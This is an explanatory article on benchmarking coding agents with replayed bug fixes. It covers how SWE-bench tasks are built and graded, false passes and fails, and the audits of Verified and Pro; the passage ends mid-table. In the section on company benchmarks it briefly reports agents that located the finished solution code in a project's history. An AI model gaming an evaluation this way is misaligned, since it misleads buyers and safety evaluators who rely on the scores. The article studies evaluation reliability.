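# Evaluating coding agents on replayed historical bug fixes: test results, attempt counts and hacked solutions

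## Why past bug fixes are used to test coding agents

A replayed bug fix tests a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. The evaluator picks a bug that human developers have already fixed, restores the project to its state just before the fix, and asks the agent to fix the bug again. The agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. The best-known collection of such tasks is *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). From 2024 to 2026, AI companies routinely quoted scores on it or its offshoots when they launched a model.

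### A small example

Suppose a website shows search results ten to a page, and someone who uses it files this report:

> When a search finds exactly 20 results, the site offers three pages, and the third one is empty.

Developers call such a report an issue. (An issue can also ask for a new feature.) The number of pages comes from a two-line function:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1
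```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. For 27 results the function gives 2 + 1 = 3 pages, which is right. For 20 results it also gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is one too many. A developer corrects the formula:

```diff
 def page_count(items, per_page):
-    return items // per_page + 1
+    return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

This notation is a diff, or patch: a list of the lines removed and added that turns one version of the code into another. Along with it the developer writes a test, a short piece of code that calls the function and checks the answer:

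```python
def test_no_empty_last_page():
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
```

The developer submits the fix and the test together as a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review and, if they approve it, merge into the project. Each saved state of the project is a commit. The new test is added to the test suite, the project's collection of automatic checks. In this example, the suite already includes a check that 27 results need three pages.

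An evaluator can turn this episode into a task. The agent starts from the base commit, which is the saved state just before the human fix (the change that the developers merged). It receives the text of the issue, but not the new test or the human fix. Software called the harness sets up the project, runs the agent, applies its diff, runs the tests and records the score. An attempt is one independent run, from a fresh start to a submitted patch. Its trajectory is the full record of the model's messages, its commands and their outputs.

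The check on 20 results is a fail-to-pass test, meaning it fails at the base commit and passes once the human fix is applied. The check on 27 results is a pass-to-pass test, which passes both before and after the fix and is used to catch new breakage. An agent whose patch passes both tests is scored as having fixed the bug.

An agent can pass both tests without fully fixing the bug. If it replaces the formula with `round(items / per_page)`, 20 results give two pages and 27 give three, so both tests pass. But 21 results also give two pages, and the last result disappears from the site. This is a false pass, a wrong or incomplete patch that the tests accept. A false fail, a correct patch that the tests reject, is just as easy to produce. Suppose the developer's test had also required zero pages for a search that finds nothing. The issue doesn't include that requirement, so an agent could sensibly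 keep the old behaviour of showing one empty page. Its patch would fix the reported problem but fail the test.

### What the method offers

Earlier coding tests for language models, such as HumanEval, mostly consisted of self-contained puzzles with answers a few lines long. Jimenez and colleagues wanted something closer to a programmer's work, so they took 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes only 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding which lines to change.

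Evaluators can use problems that real users ran into instead of inventing them, and a computer can grade the answers by running the tests. The human fix shows that a solution exists. Evaluators can also compare the agent's diff with it, though the agent may solve the problem in another way.

Past bug fixes are also plentiful. The 12 projects alone yielded about 90,000 pull requests. Only one in forty survived the filters, but the procedure needs almost no human labour and works on any Python project on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. Jimenez and colleagues noted that evaluators could therefore keep adding issues newer than a model's training data, so that the model cannot have seen the answers.

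This method assumes that a patch which passes the old tests has fixed the bug. SWE-bench counts a task as resolved if the patch applies cleanly and every associated test passes. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in most tasks only one test checks whether the bug is fixed. A median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the program still works, but those tests also passed while the bug was there, so they cannot show that it is gone.

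OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and that these tests can be too strict as a standard for every possible solution. A test that checks too little or is too strict does little harm when colleagues also read the code, but it does more harm when a solution is judged only by whether it passes.

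### The older field of program repair

Researchers were replaying stored bugs long before language models could write code. They worked in automated program repair, which builds tools that fix bugs without human help. In 2009, Westley Weimer and three colleagues presented GenProg, an early tool that used genetic programming. It made small random edits to a faulty program, kept the variants that passed more tests, and made new variants from those. Many later tools also generated candidate patches and ran the test suite on each until one passed. To compare these tools, researchers assembled collections such as Defects4J, a set of real bugs from open-source Java software. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) treats SWE-bench as the latest in this line of benchmarks.

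For years, researchers mostly counted the patches that passed tests and seldom checked whether they were correct. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard checked patches from GenProg and two similar tools, AE and RSRepair. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they showed that the overwhelming majority of the passing patches were wrong. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) reports that Qi and colleagues then wrote extra tests that exposed the errors. When GenProg used those tests to guide its search, it found no patches, so its earlier successes had depended on weak tests.

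*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes every test in the suite used to validate it. A correct patch must also have no hidden defects and introduce no new ones. If the tests are fair, a correct patch should pass them all, but many patches that pass are still incorrect.

The result held on more than one set of bugs. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* also describes a study in which people read GenProg's patches for Defects4J and judged a large majority incorrect. Sorting correct patches from incorrect ones automatically was hard. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) compared how programs ran before and after patching, using 139 patches from five repair systems. The method rejected 56.3% of the incorrect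 patches without rejecting any correct ones, but it missed the other 43.7%.

These error rates can't be applied directly to today's agents. GenProg searched for code that passed the same tests used to grade it, so it could exploit gaps in those tests. Martinez and Franch note that a SWE-bench task, much like a real bug report, comes without the tests that expose the bug. An agent that has never seen a test is less likely to pass it with a wrong fix. The distinction between plausible and correct patches still applies, because a SWE-bench score is a count of patches that pass the tests, and some of those may be incorrect.

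### From 2% to 95%

The first SWE-bench scores were low. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 4.8% of the tasks when given the files that the human fix had changed, and 1.96% when a search tool chose the files. OpenAI's GPT-4, tested on a quarter of the tasks, resolved 1.7% of them when given the right files. Each model received a long text and wrote a patch. It could not explore the project or run anything, as an agent can.

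In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked, and its scores became the standard ones to cite. When Martinez and Franch reviewed its public leaderboard in September 2025, the best entry had 76.8%. Two months later Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to pass 80%, scoring 80.9%, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5 With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* reported. By June 2026 a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, at 95.0%. That gap is only two or three of the 500 tasks, and the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models.

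SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, did not stay useful any longer. Its tasks are bigger and require changes across several files, and 731 of them are public. On these, according to OpenAI, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 held the record in December 2025 with 55.6%, and the 80.3% matches the score of Claude Mythos 5 half a year later. OpenAI had recommended both benchmarks but withdrew its support for Verified in February 2026 and for Pro that July, after finding serious flaws in each.

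By autumn 2026, SWE-bench was appearing less often in model releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, still reports scores on three variants: 81.2% on Pro, 89.1% on Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages) and 54.7% on Multimodal, where the issues come with screenshots and design mock-ups. Its summary table no longer includes Verified. The coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the same month, has no SWE-bench row. Neither does the comparison in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, printed when Anthropic launched its next model in November, nor the benchmark table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Makers of smaller models were slower to drop SWE-bench. In July, Poolside (2026) was still using Pro and Multilingual to compare its open-weight model Laguna S 2.1 with rivals.

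FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, has replaced SWE-bench in most of these November tables. According to Anthropic's description of version 1.1, its 150 tasks are still based on real pull requests in open-source projects, including fixes to the networking library aiohttp. The projects' own maintainers wrote the tasks, though, and Cognition's researchers reviewed each one. The grading covers code quality as well as the hidden tests, and an edit outside the task's scope counts as a failure even if it helps. Scores are much lower than on SWE-bench. The highest score on version 2.0 in Journal du Net's comparison was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

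Other replacements do not replay past bug fixes. DeepSWE uses 113 tasks written from scratch, so that no model can have seen a human fix during training. Journal du Net's table lists FrontierSWE v2 under bug resolution, but Anthropic describes it as 34 very long engineering and research projects, such as translating a physics program from Fortran into Rust.

### Who relies on the scores

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra writes that SWE-bench Verified scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He also imagines an engineering director who reads "70%" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around a model that can supposedly handle incoming bugs, without ever learning what the tests behind the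 number checked. Sellers know that buyers read these scores, and 74 of the 133 entries that Martinez and Franch examined on the Verified leaderboard came from companies.

AI developers also use coding evaluations to decide what they can safely release. OpenAI says that accurate measurement of its models' abilities matters for deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. One category in the framework, AI self-improvement, covers a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first of the company's public models to reach the "High" level in that category, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Programming skill is relevant to that ability, but a SWE-bench score alone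 could hardly determine the rating. Anthropic keeps coding results and risk assessment further apart, reporting its SWE-bench results in a chapter on general capabilities and its assessment of catastrophic risk in another.

Of the two kinds of grading error, false passes are the greater risk to a company buying a coding tool, because they make the tool look better than it is. False fails can be worse for safety decisions, because they make a model look less capable than it is, and the developer may then release it with too few safeguards.

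## Turning a past commit into a task

A popular project's history contains thousands of bug reports, old versions of the code and tests, but rarely an environment in which the old code still runs. Evaluators lose many candidate tasks trying to rebuild one.

### Finding candidates

Jimenez and colleagues started SWE-bench from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. They found each package's GitHub repository (the project's files and their recorded history) and checked that its licence permitted free use. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have clear rules for contributors and more thorough tests. The 12 projects in the benchmark include the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy.

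A script then went through all 93,139 pull requests in the 12 projects and kept those that met three conditions:

- The developers had merged the change.
- The change resolved at least one issue. The script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, the description and the commit messages.
- The change edited a file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggests that the developer had added a test for the fix.

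Only 11,407 pull requests, about one in eight, met all three.

The titles and texts of the linked issues become the problem statement the agent reads. To keep out discussion of the solution, the script drops comments written after the developer's first commit, though the person who reported the bug may already have suggested a fix. The script also splits the developer's diff in two. Changes to files with a test-related path form the test patch, and everything else counts as the human fix. In the search-page example, the corrected formula would go into the human fix and `test_no_empty_last_page` into the test patch.

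Jimenez and colleagues also made their own copy of every repository, because maintainers sometimes rewrite a project's history and a task can't be used once its base commit has disappeared.

### Running the tests before and after the fix

To learn whether a candidate's tests detect the bug, the evaluator has to run them with the Python version and libraries that the project used at the time. Jimenez and colleagues considered a single environment for each project, but the setup for the newest version often failed on older ones. A separate environment for every task would have been the most reliable option but would have taken far too much manual work. They settled on one environment per release version, which they built by hand from the project's installation guides.

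The harness then takes each candidate through the same steps:

1. It resets the project to the base commit and installs it.
2. It adds the test patch, runs the test files that the patch touches, and records the result of every test.
3. It applies the human fix and runs the same files again.

Comparing the two records shows which tests are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass. Grading excludes tests that fail both times and tests that the human fix breaks.

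The harness discards a candidate if any step crashes or if no test goes from failing to passing. It also discards candidates whose first run stops with an error about a missing name, because this often means that the tests call a function the developer created for the fix, whose name an agent could not guess. This check missed some cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task that passed the check even though its tests import a function that appears only in the human fix.

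The filters did not treat all projects alike, as the counts for Django and Matplotlib show:

| Stage | All 12 projects | Django | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 16,914 | 16,545 |
| Merged, linked to an issue and editing tests | 11,407 | 2,880 | 1,057 |
| Installs, runs and has a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 850 | 184 |

### Grading a patch

When an agent submits a patch, the harness takes a fresh copy of the base commit, installs it in the matching environment, adds the test patch and the agent's patch, and runs the test files. If the agent's patch does not apply, the harness tries to repair its formatting, for instance by recalculating the line numbers. If it still does not apply, the attempt scores zero. A test missing from the results counts as a failure.

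The procedure that Jimenez and colleagues published applies the developers' tests first and the agent's patch second. If the agent has edited the same test files, its patch may fail to apply or may change the tests that grade it. Applying the agent's patch first and then restoring the graded test files is safer because it overwrites any changes the agent made to them.

Let *F* be the task's fail-to-pass tests and *P* its pass-to-pass tests. For an agent's patch *a*, let *r*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) be 1 if test *t* passes and 0 if it does not. The grading rule is then:

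$$\text{resolved}(a) = \prod_{t \in F \cup P} r_t(a)$$

A single failure makes the product 0, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores the same as an empty patch. The benchmark score is the average of this product over all tasks.

Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the harness runs only the test files that the developer's test patch touched. The set *P* therefore leaves out tests in all other files, and a patch that breaks a distant part of the project can still pass.

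### What breaks when old code has to run again

Many projects depend on outside libraries without stating exactly which versions they need. Suppose the search page relied on a date library in 2019 and its installation file asked for any version. Installing the project today would fetch the newest release, which may lack a function that the old code calls. The tests would then fail whatever the agent did. OpenAI lists similar problems as one reason the original SWE-bench made models look weaker than they were, since some tests failed only because of the operating system or the Python version.

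The usual remedy is a container, a sealed package that holds the project and fixed versions of everything it needs. In 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released a harness that uses Docker containers. The evaluations in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still use only the 484 of 500 tasks that the research institute could validate on its own machines. Two laboratories that report Verified scores may therefore have run slightly different sets of tasks.

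One set of installation steps seldom works across a project's whole history. SWE-bench based its steps on the latest task in each release version, so an earlier commit in the same version could fail to install and be excluded. Newer pipelines use a language model to work out the steps. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, built the Foresight-SWE benchmark from pairs of pull requests in which the second fixes a bug that the first introduced. An agent worked out the installation and test commands for each pair, and the pipeline then rebuilt every environment from scratch to check the commands.

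Even so, only 2,262 of the 11,609 candidate pairs met the criteria for a suitable pair. Of those, 815 also ran and gave the expected test results, and 492 remained after a check of the problem statements. Patel and colleagues used only changes from 2021 to 2026, because older projects are harder to rebuild reliably. That limit would exclude roughly half of SWE-bench Verified, whose oldest issues are about 12 years old.

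Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, are a particular problem when a patch must pass every test. The average SWE-bench task has about 120 tests. If each failed by chance once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a correct patch would be marked wrong about 11% of the time. Builders look for flaky tests by running them repeatedly with the human fix in place, but a few repetitions catch only the tests that fail most often. A test that fails one run in twenty has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row.

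Some pull requests also mix several fixes. One change to SymPy repaired three separate faults in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, and its description listed all three issues. SWE-bench should have combined the text of all three issues, but the task's problem statement contains only one, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI attributed such mismatches to open-source development, where issues, code and tests grow out of long exchanges between people and don't always form a self-contained task. Patel and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by excluding fixes bundled with substantial unrelated changes.

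### SWE-bench Verified: discarding doubtful tasks

According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the 2,294 in SWE-bench. The developers first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers judged each task separately. They rated how badly the issue was underspecified and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 meant a severe problem.

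OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague description and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults, leaving about 540 tasks. It conceded that the rule was probably overzealous, but it preferred losing some sound tasks to keeping broken ones. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI included as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

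GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, using the best open-source agent that OpenAI tried. Part of the rise came from Verified having easier tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of those in Verified.

OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that scores had risen within the groups too, most clearly in the two easiest. It took this as a sign that the review had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the difficulty ratings assumed that a task had no faults and so did not count the work of making sense of a vague report. Removing vague reports also makes each group easier.

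### SWE-Bench Pro: rewriting the description

For Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, human experts added missing context to vague tasks instead of discarding them, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. To find candidate tasks, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the newer one fixes a bug or adds a feature and includes tests that fail without the change. The change did not need a linked issue, because a person would write the task description anyway.

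Each description has up to three parts. The problem statement is written like an ordinary issue and draws on the original commits, pull request and discussion. A list of requirements states the behaviour that the tests check, such as the web addresses a new feature should respond to. Where the tests call classes or functions by name, an interface section gives those names, so an agent does not fail for choosing different ones. Engineers built the environments by hand as Docker containers. The builders ran the tests three times and dropped any that did not pass consistently, and reviewers removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the description.

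Deng and colleagues acknowledge that all this detail may make the tasks too prescriptive. An agent that does well on Pro has shown that it can carry out a specification. The original SWE-bench did more to test a different skill, working out what a two-line complaint is about, though it often did so unfairly.

Pro also deliberately uses larger tasks. It excludes edits of up to about ten lines, and its average human fix changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro limits each project to about 100 tasks so that no single project can dominate the score.

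The 1,865 tasks fall into three sets:

- **Public:** 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download.
- **Held-out:** 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps them private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.
- **Commercial:** 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belonged to start-ups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code.

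Deng and colleagues chose the licences and private code partly to reduce the chance that models had seen the code in training. In the first results, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial one, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the complexity of company code. The models' unfamiliarity with that code could also have lowered their scores, and the two sets differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

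### Replaying a company's own changes

A company can test how an agent would do on its own software by replaying changes it has already merged. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, built a test set this way from bugs that Google's developers had fixed in the summer of 2024. They kept only bugs with exactly one patch and patches for exactly one bug, which excluded mixed changes. They also excluded reports with screenshots, fixes of 150 lines or more, and changes to files that are hard to test, such as web-page layouts and configuration files. They ran the tests before and after each fix, then read the remaining cases and removed those whose tests required a name or text that nobody could infer from the report or the code. The final set has 178 bugs.

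The work gave Google a test in the languages its developers use, among them Java, C++, TypeScript and Kotlin. Rondon and colleagues also compared SWE-bench with 2,000 Google bugs, taken from an early stage of the filtering, and found large differences. About 60% of SWE-bench issues contain at least two terms that look like names from the code, which an agent can search for, compared with only 18% of the Google reports. The Google fixes also touched more files and were much longer. About 40% were under 100 lines, whereas almost all SWE-bench fixes are. An agent's score on one set may therefore be a poor predictor of its score on the other.

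Old environments can be even harder to preserve inside a company. Large firms often keep all their code in one shared repository, with build systems that change constantly. *REAP* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes tasks from developers' real sessions with a company's coding assistant, and reports that the pipeline has to produce a new benchmark periodically because old snapshots stop working. Scores from different years then refer to different tasks, so the company cannot easily tell whether a newer agent is better or was given easier tasks.

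Smaller teams have trouble finding enough good cases. Superconductor, which sells a shared workspace for developers and coding agents, tested 38 agent configurations on ten of its own pull requests. Rajendhran writes in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that the team chose substantial changes it was proud of and gave the agents specifications inferred from the finished code. Some agents found that code in the project's history. Ten pull requests are too few to separate agents of similar ability, and ones chosen this way are unlikely to resemble the team's everyday bugs. A specification inferred from the solution may also be clearer than anything a developer had at the time.

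*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) recommends starting from the work the team intends to delegate. For each past change, the team should save the original request, the base commit, the merged patch and the tests, and note what the developers knew when they began. Changes without a written request or tests should stay on the list, marked as gaps, because dropping them may make the evaluation easier than the real work.

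Private results are useful mainly to the people who produce them. Ganhotra notes that AI companies now report scores from internal benchmarks next to the public ones. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE without disclosing the tasks or how anyone had vetted them, so outsiders cannot check the score. Ganhotra would hold private benchmarks to the same standard as public ones, with a published account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed.

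### What the filters select

Django and Matplotlib began with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django ended up with more than four times as many tasks. Django's share of the total grew at every stage, from 18% of the pull requests to 25% of the candidates and 37% of the finished tasks, and it is nearly half in Verified. The automatic filters favour projects whose developers link their fixes to issues, add tests and keep the software easy to install. They do not measure how many bugs a project has or how serious those bugs are.

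Brand and Denain, who examined Verified for Epoch AI, found that five of the 12 projects supply over 80% of its tasks and the five smallest only about 8%. An agent that knows Django well has a large advantage. They also cite Amazon's classification of the tasks as 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Most of these bugs are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer familiar with the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four bugs from the under-15-minute category, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four bugs are too few to correct the estimates. The original human fixes in that category change five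 lines on average, which also suggests that the tasks are modest.

Brand and Denain trace this to how the tasks were selected. A merged change that comes with its own test is usually a small, isolated repair, and the human review then removes issues that a developer could have solved after asking a few questions. Filters for flaky tests also tend to remove intermittent bugs, which are hard to catch with a test that fails every time. Problems with a page's appearance often drop out because they have no automatic test.

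The source of the bug reports can matter as much as the filters. People reported 78 of Google's 178 bugs, and automatic tools reported the other 100, often with instructions for reproducing the fault. With 20 attempts at each bug, Google's agent produced a patch that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs but only 25.6% of the human-reported ones. The result for the whole set, about 52%, therefore depends heavily on the mix of the two kinds.

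Benchmarks built in much the same way can test different things. Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 tasks from five collections by how widely each human fix spreads across the project, how much of it is new code, and how central, complex and frequently edited the affected code is. SWE-bench Verified differed on all three measures from SWE-Gym Lite, a set of similar tasks from other projects. Across six combinations of model and agent software, successful runs tended to involve compact changes to less central code. The comparison does not prove that such changes are easier, since the collections also differ in other ways. If they are easier, an agent will score higher on a benchmark full of small, isolated fixes than on a project's full list of open bugs.

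## Correct fixes that the tests reject

A developer who fixes a bug usually writes the test with the finished fix at hand. The test calls the new function by the name the developer chose and expects the exact value it returns. When the bug fix is replayed, an agent that has never seen the original must match these choices to pass, even though the developer could have chosen differently.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, judge whether tests are fair by imagining several competent developers who know the project and have read the task description, but have seen neither the tests nor the human fix. The tests are fair if a correct fix from each developer would pass the fail-to-pass tests. Only reasonable fixes count, so tests can fairly reject a patch that handles the exact example in the issue but leaves the same bug for closely related inputs.

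False fails are harder to prove than false passes. One wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak. But a patch that fails may be wrong, so someone has to compare it with a bug report that leaves out a lot.

### Unstated names and unstated behaviour

The task pylint-4551 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer's fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it in this line:

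```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

That name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could give its own helper another name, or put the new code in an existing function, and still produce the right diagram. Python would then stop at the import line before running any test in the file, and the attempt would score zero. OpenAI calls tests like this narrow because they enforce an implementation detail that the description doesn't specify.

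The trouble with sympy-18199, the SymPy change that fixed three issues at once, is that its tests check extra behaviour. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that *x*<sup>n</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue in the task description gives the example *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17. Since 17 divides *a*, the remainder is 0 and *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The obvious repair is to add 0 to the answers whenever *p* divides *a*. The developer's pull request did more than that. Its notes say that `nthroot_mod` now also supports composite moduli, which are values of *p* that are not prime. An agent that has read only the one issue has no reason to attempt this. OpenAI calls tests that check such additions wide.

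Adding one sentence that names `get_annotation` would make the pylint task fair and leave the work it requires almost unchanged. The text missing from the SymPy task describes further repairs, so adding it would make that task bigger.

In django-16667, a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year, and the reporter asks only that it stop crashing. But the test requires the field to return the string `0-0-0`. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent could reasonably make the field return the submitted values instead, as it already does for other invalid dates, and that this fix would fail the test.

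A misleading description does more harm than an incomplete one, because an agent that follows it carefully can write a fix that the tests reject. The task pylint-4661 comes from a request for pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share`. The test instead expects the folder for cached files. None of the 30 best public entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved this task, and at least one of the rejected patches used the exact location given in the issue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contradiction in Pro, where the description says that a function receives one type of object but the test passes it another.

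The harness can also cause a false fail when the description and the tests are both sound. One task from the flipt project replaces a configuration setting, and every correct patch has to update an example configuration file. The developers' test patch edits the same file. Pro's old harness could not apply the test patch on top of the agent's version, so it marked correct work as failed. Dan and colleagues count 44 runs by two models that failed this way across the benchmark.

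### OpenAI's audit of Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six percentage points, to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

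They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. Of the 138, 49 (35.5%) had narrow tests, 26 (18.8%) had wide tests, and 7 (5.1%) had other faults. OpenAI judged that these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

The 59.4% does not apply to Verified as a whole, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500. The real share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and o3 may have passed some unfair tests by happening to make the same choices as the developer. Epoch AI's earlier judgement that the benchmark's error rate is relatively low covers all the tasks, so it conflicts with OpenAI's finding less than it would if the 59.4% applied to the whole benchmark.

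Flaws in 16% of the tasks could account for most of a high-scoring model's failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and 82 tasks are flawed. But Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, failing only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed about 60 of the flawed tasks, which OpenAI considered close to impossible. Either OpenAI overestimated how much some of the flaws mattered, or the model had been trained on details that the descriptions omit. OpenAI found signs that other models had learned such details by seeing the tasks in training, and that they did better on those tasks as a result.

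### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and then audited it too. An automatic filter went through the 731 public tasks, reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways, as it explains in its July 2026 audit:

- **AI agents with a human supervisor.** The agents could search the project, run its tests and study failed attempts. After several passes over each task, a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.
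- **Software engineers.** Five engineers assessed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the human fix before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Part of the difference may come from what each side looked at. A description that seems vague by itself can be clear to someone who has studied the surrounding code, so OpenAI gave the agents access to the project. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task, which is why OpenAI considered the agents' labels conservative.

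The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and so let wrong fixes through. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This 5.3-point gap is nearly as large as the overall gap of 6.7 points, so the two reviews may have disagreed much less about tests that are too strict, though the categories overlap and the figures can't simply be subtracted.

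OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. That figure includes tasks with weak tests, so it isn't the rate at which tests reject correct fixes. It also leaves out any flaws that the initial filter missed. In the same post, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro, less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8.

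Scale AI, the company behind Pro, then revised the benchmark. Dan and colleagues report repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but over half of the 480 had defects in the grading setup or the software environment, and many of those repairs only stopped the harness from running more of the project's tests than it needed. The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 tasks and a description that contradicted the tests in 15, together 21% of the benchmark. Each task is counted only under its main repair, so some of the others may have had the same faults.

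### What happens when the tests are loosened

Aggarwal and Hu wanted a cheaper way to find strict tests than a panel of engineers. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the project's code or the human fix. Each model listed what the tests required and decided whether the description specified each requirement. It then scored the task from 1 (the tests check what the description says) to 4 (the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix). A task counted as overspecified only if both models scored it 3 or 4.

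Aggarwal and Hu measured this method's accuracy on 206 tasks for which earlier evidence was clear. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict. They wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. The method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. For Pro, the method missed more of the known cases, and false alarms could not be counted because no tasks were known to be fair.

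Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of 731 Pro tasks (35%). The Verified figure is somewhat above the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit, as expected, since the search included the easier tasks. Some flags may be mistakes, because the models could not see conventions in the code that would have settled a detail.

The flagged Verified tasks were much harder for agents. On average, the 30 best public entries solved 31% of them, compared with 88% of the other tasks. Harder bugs are more likely to have strict tests, but the gap remains when tasks are grouped by how long reviewers thought the fix would take:

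| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Flagged | Solved, flagged tasks | Solved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
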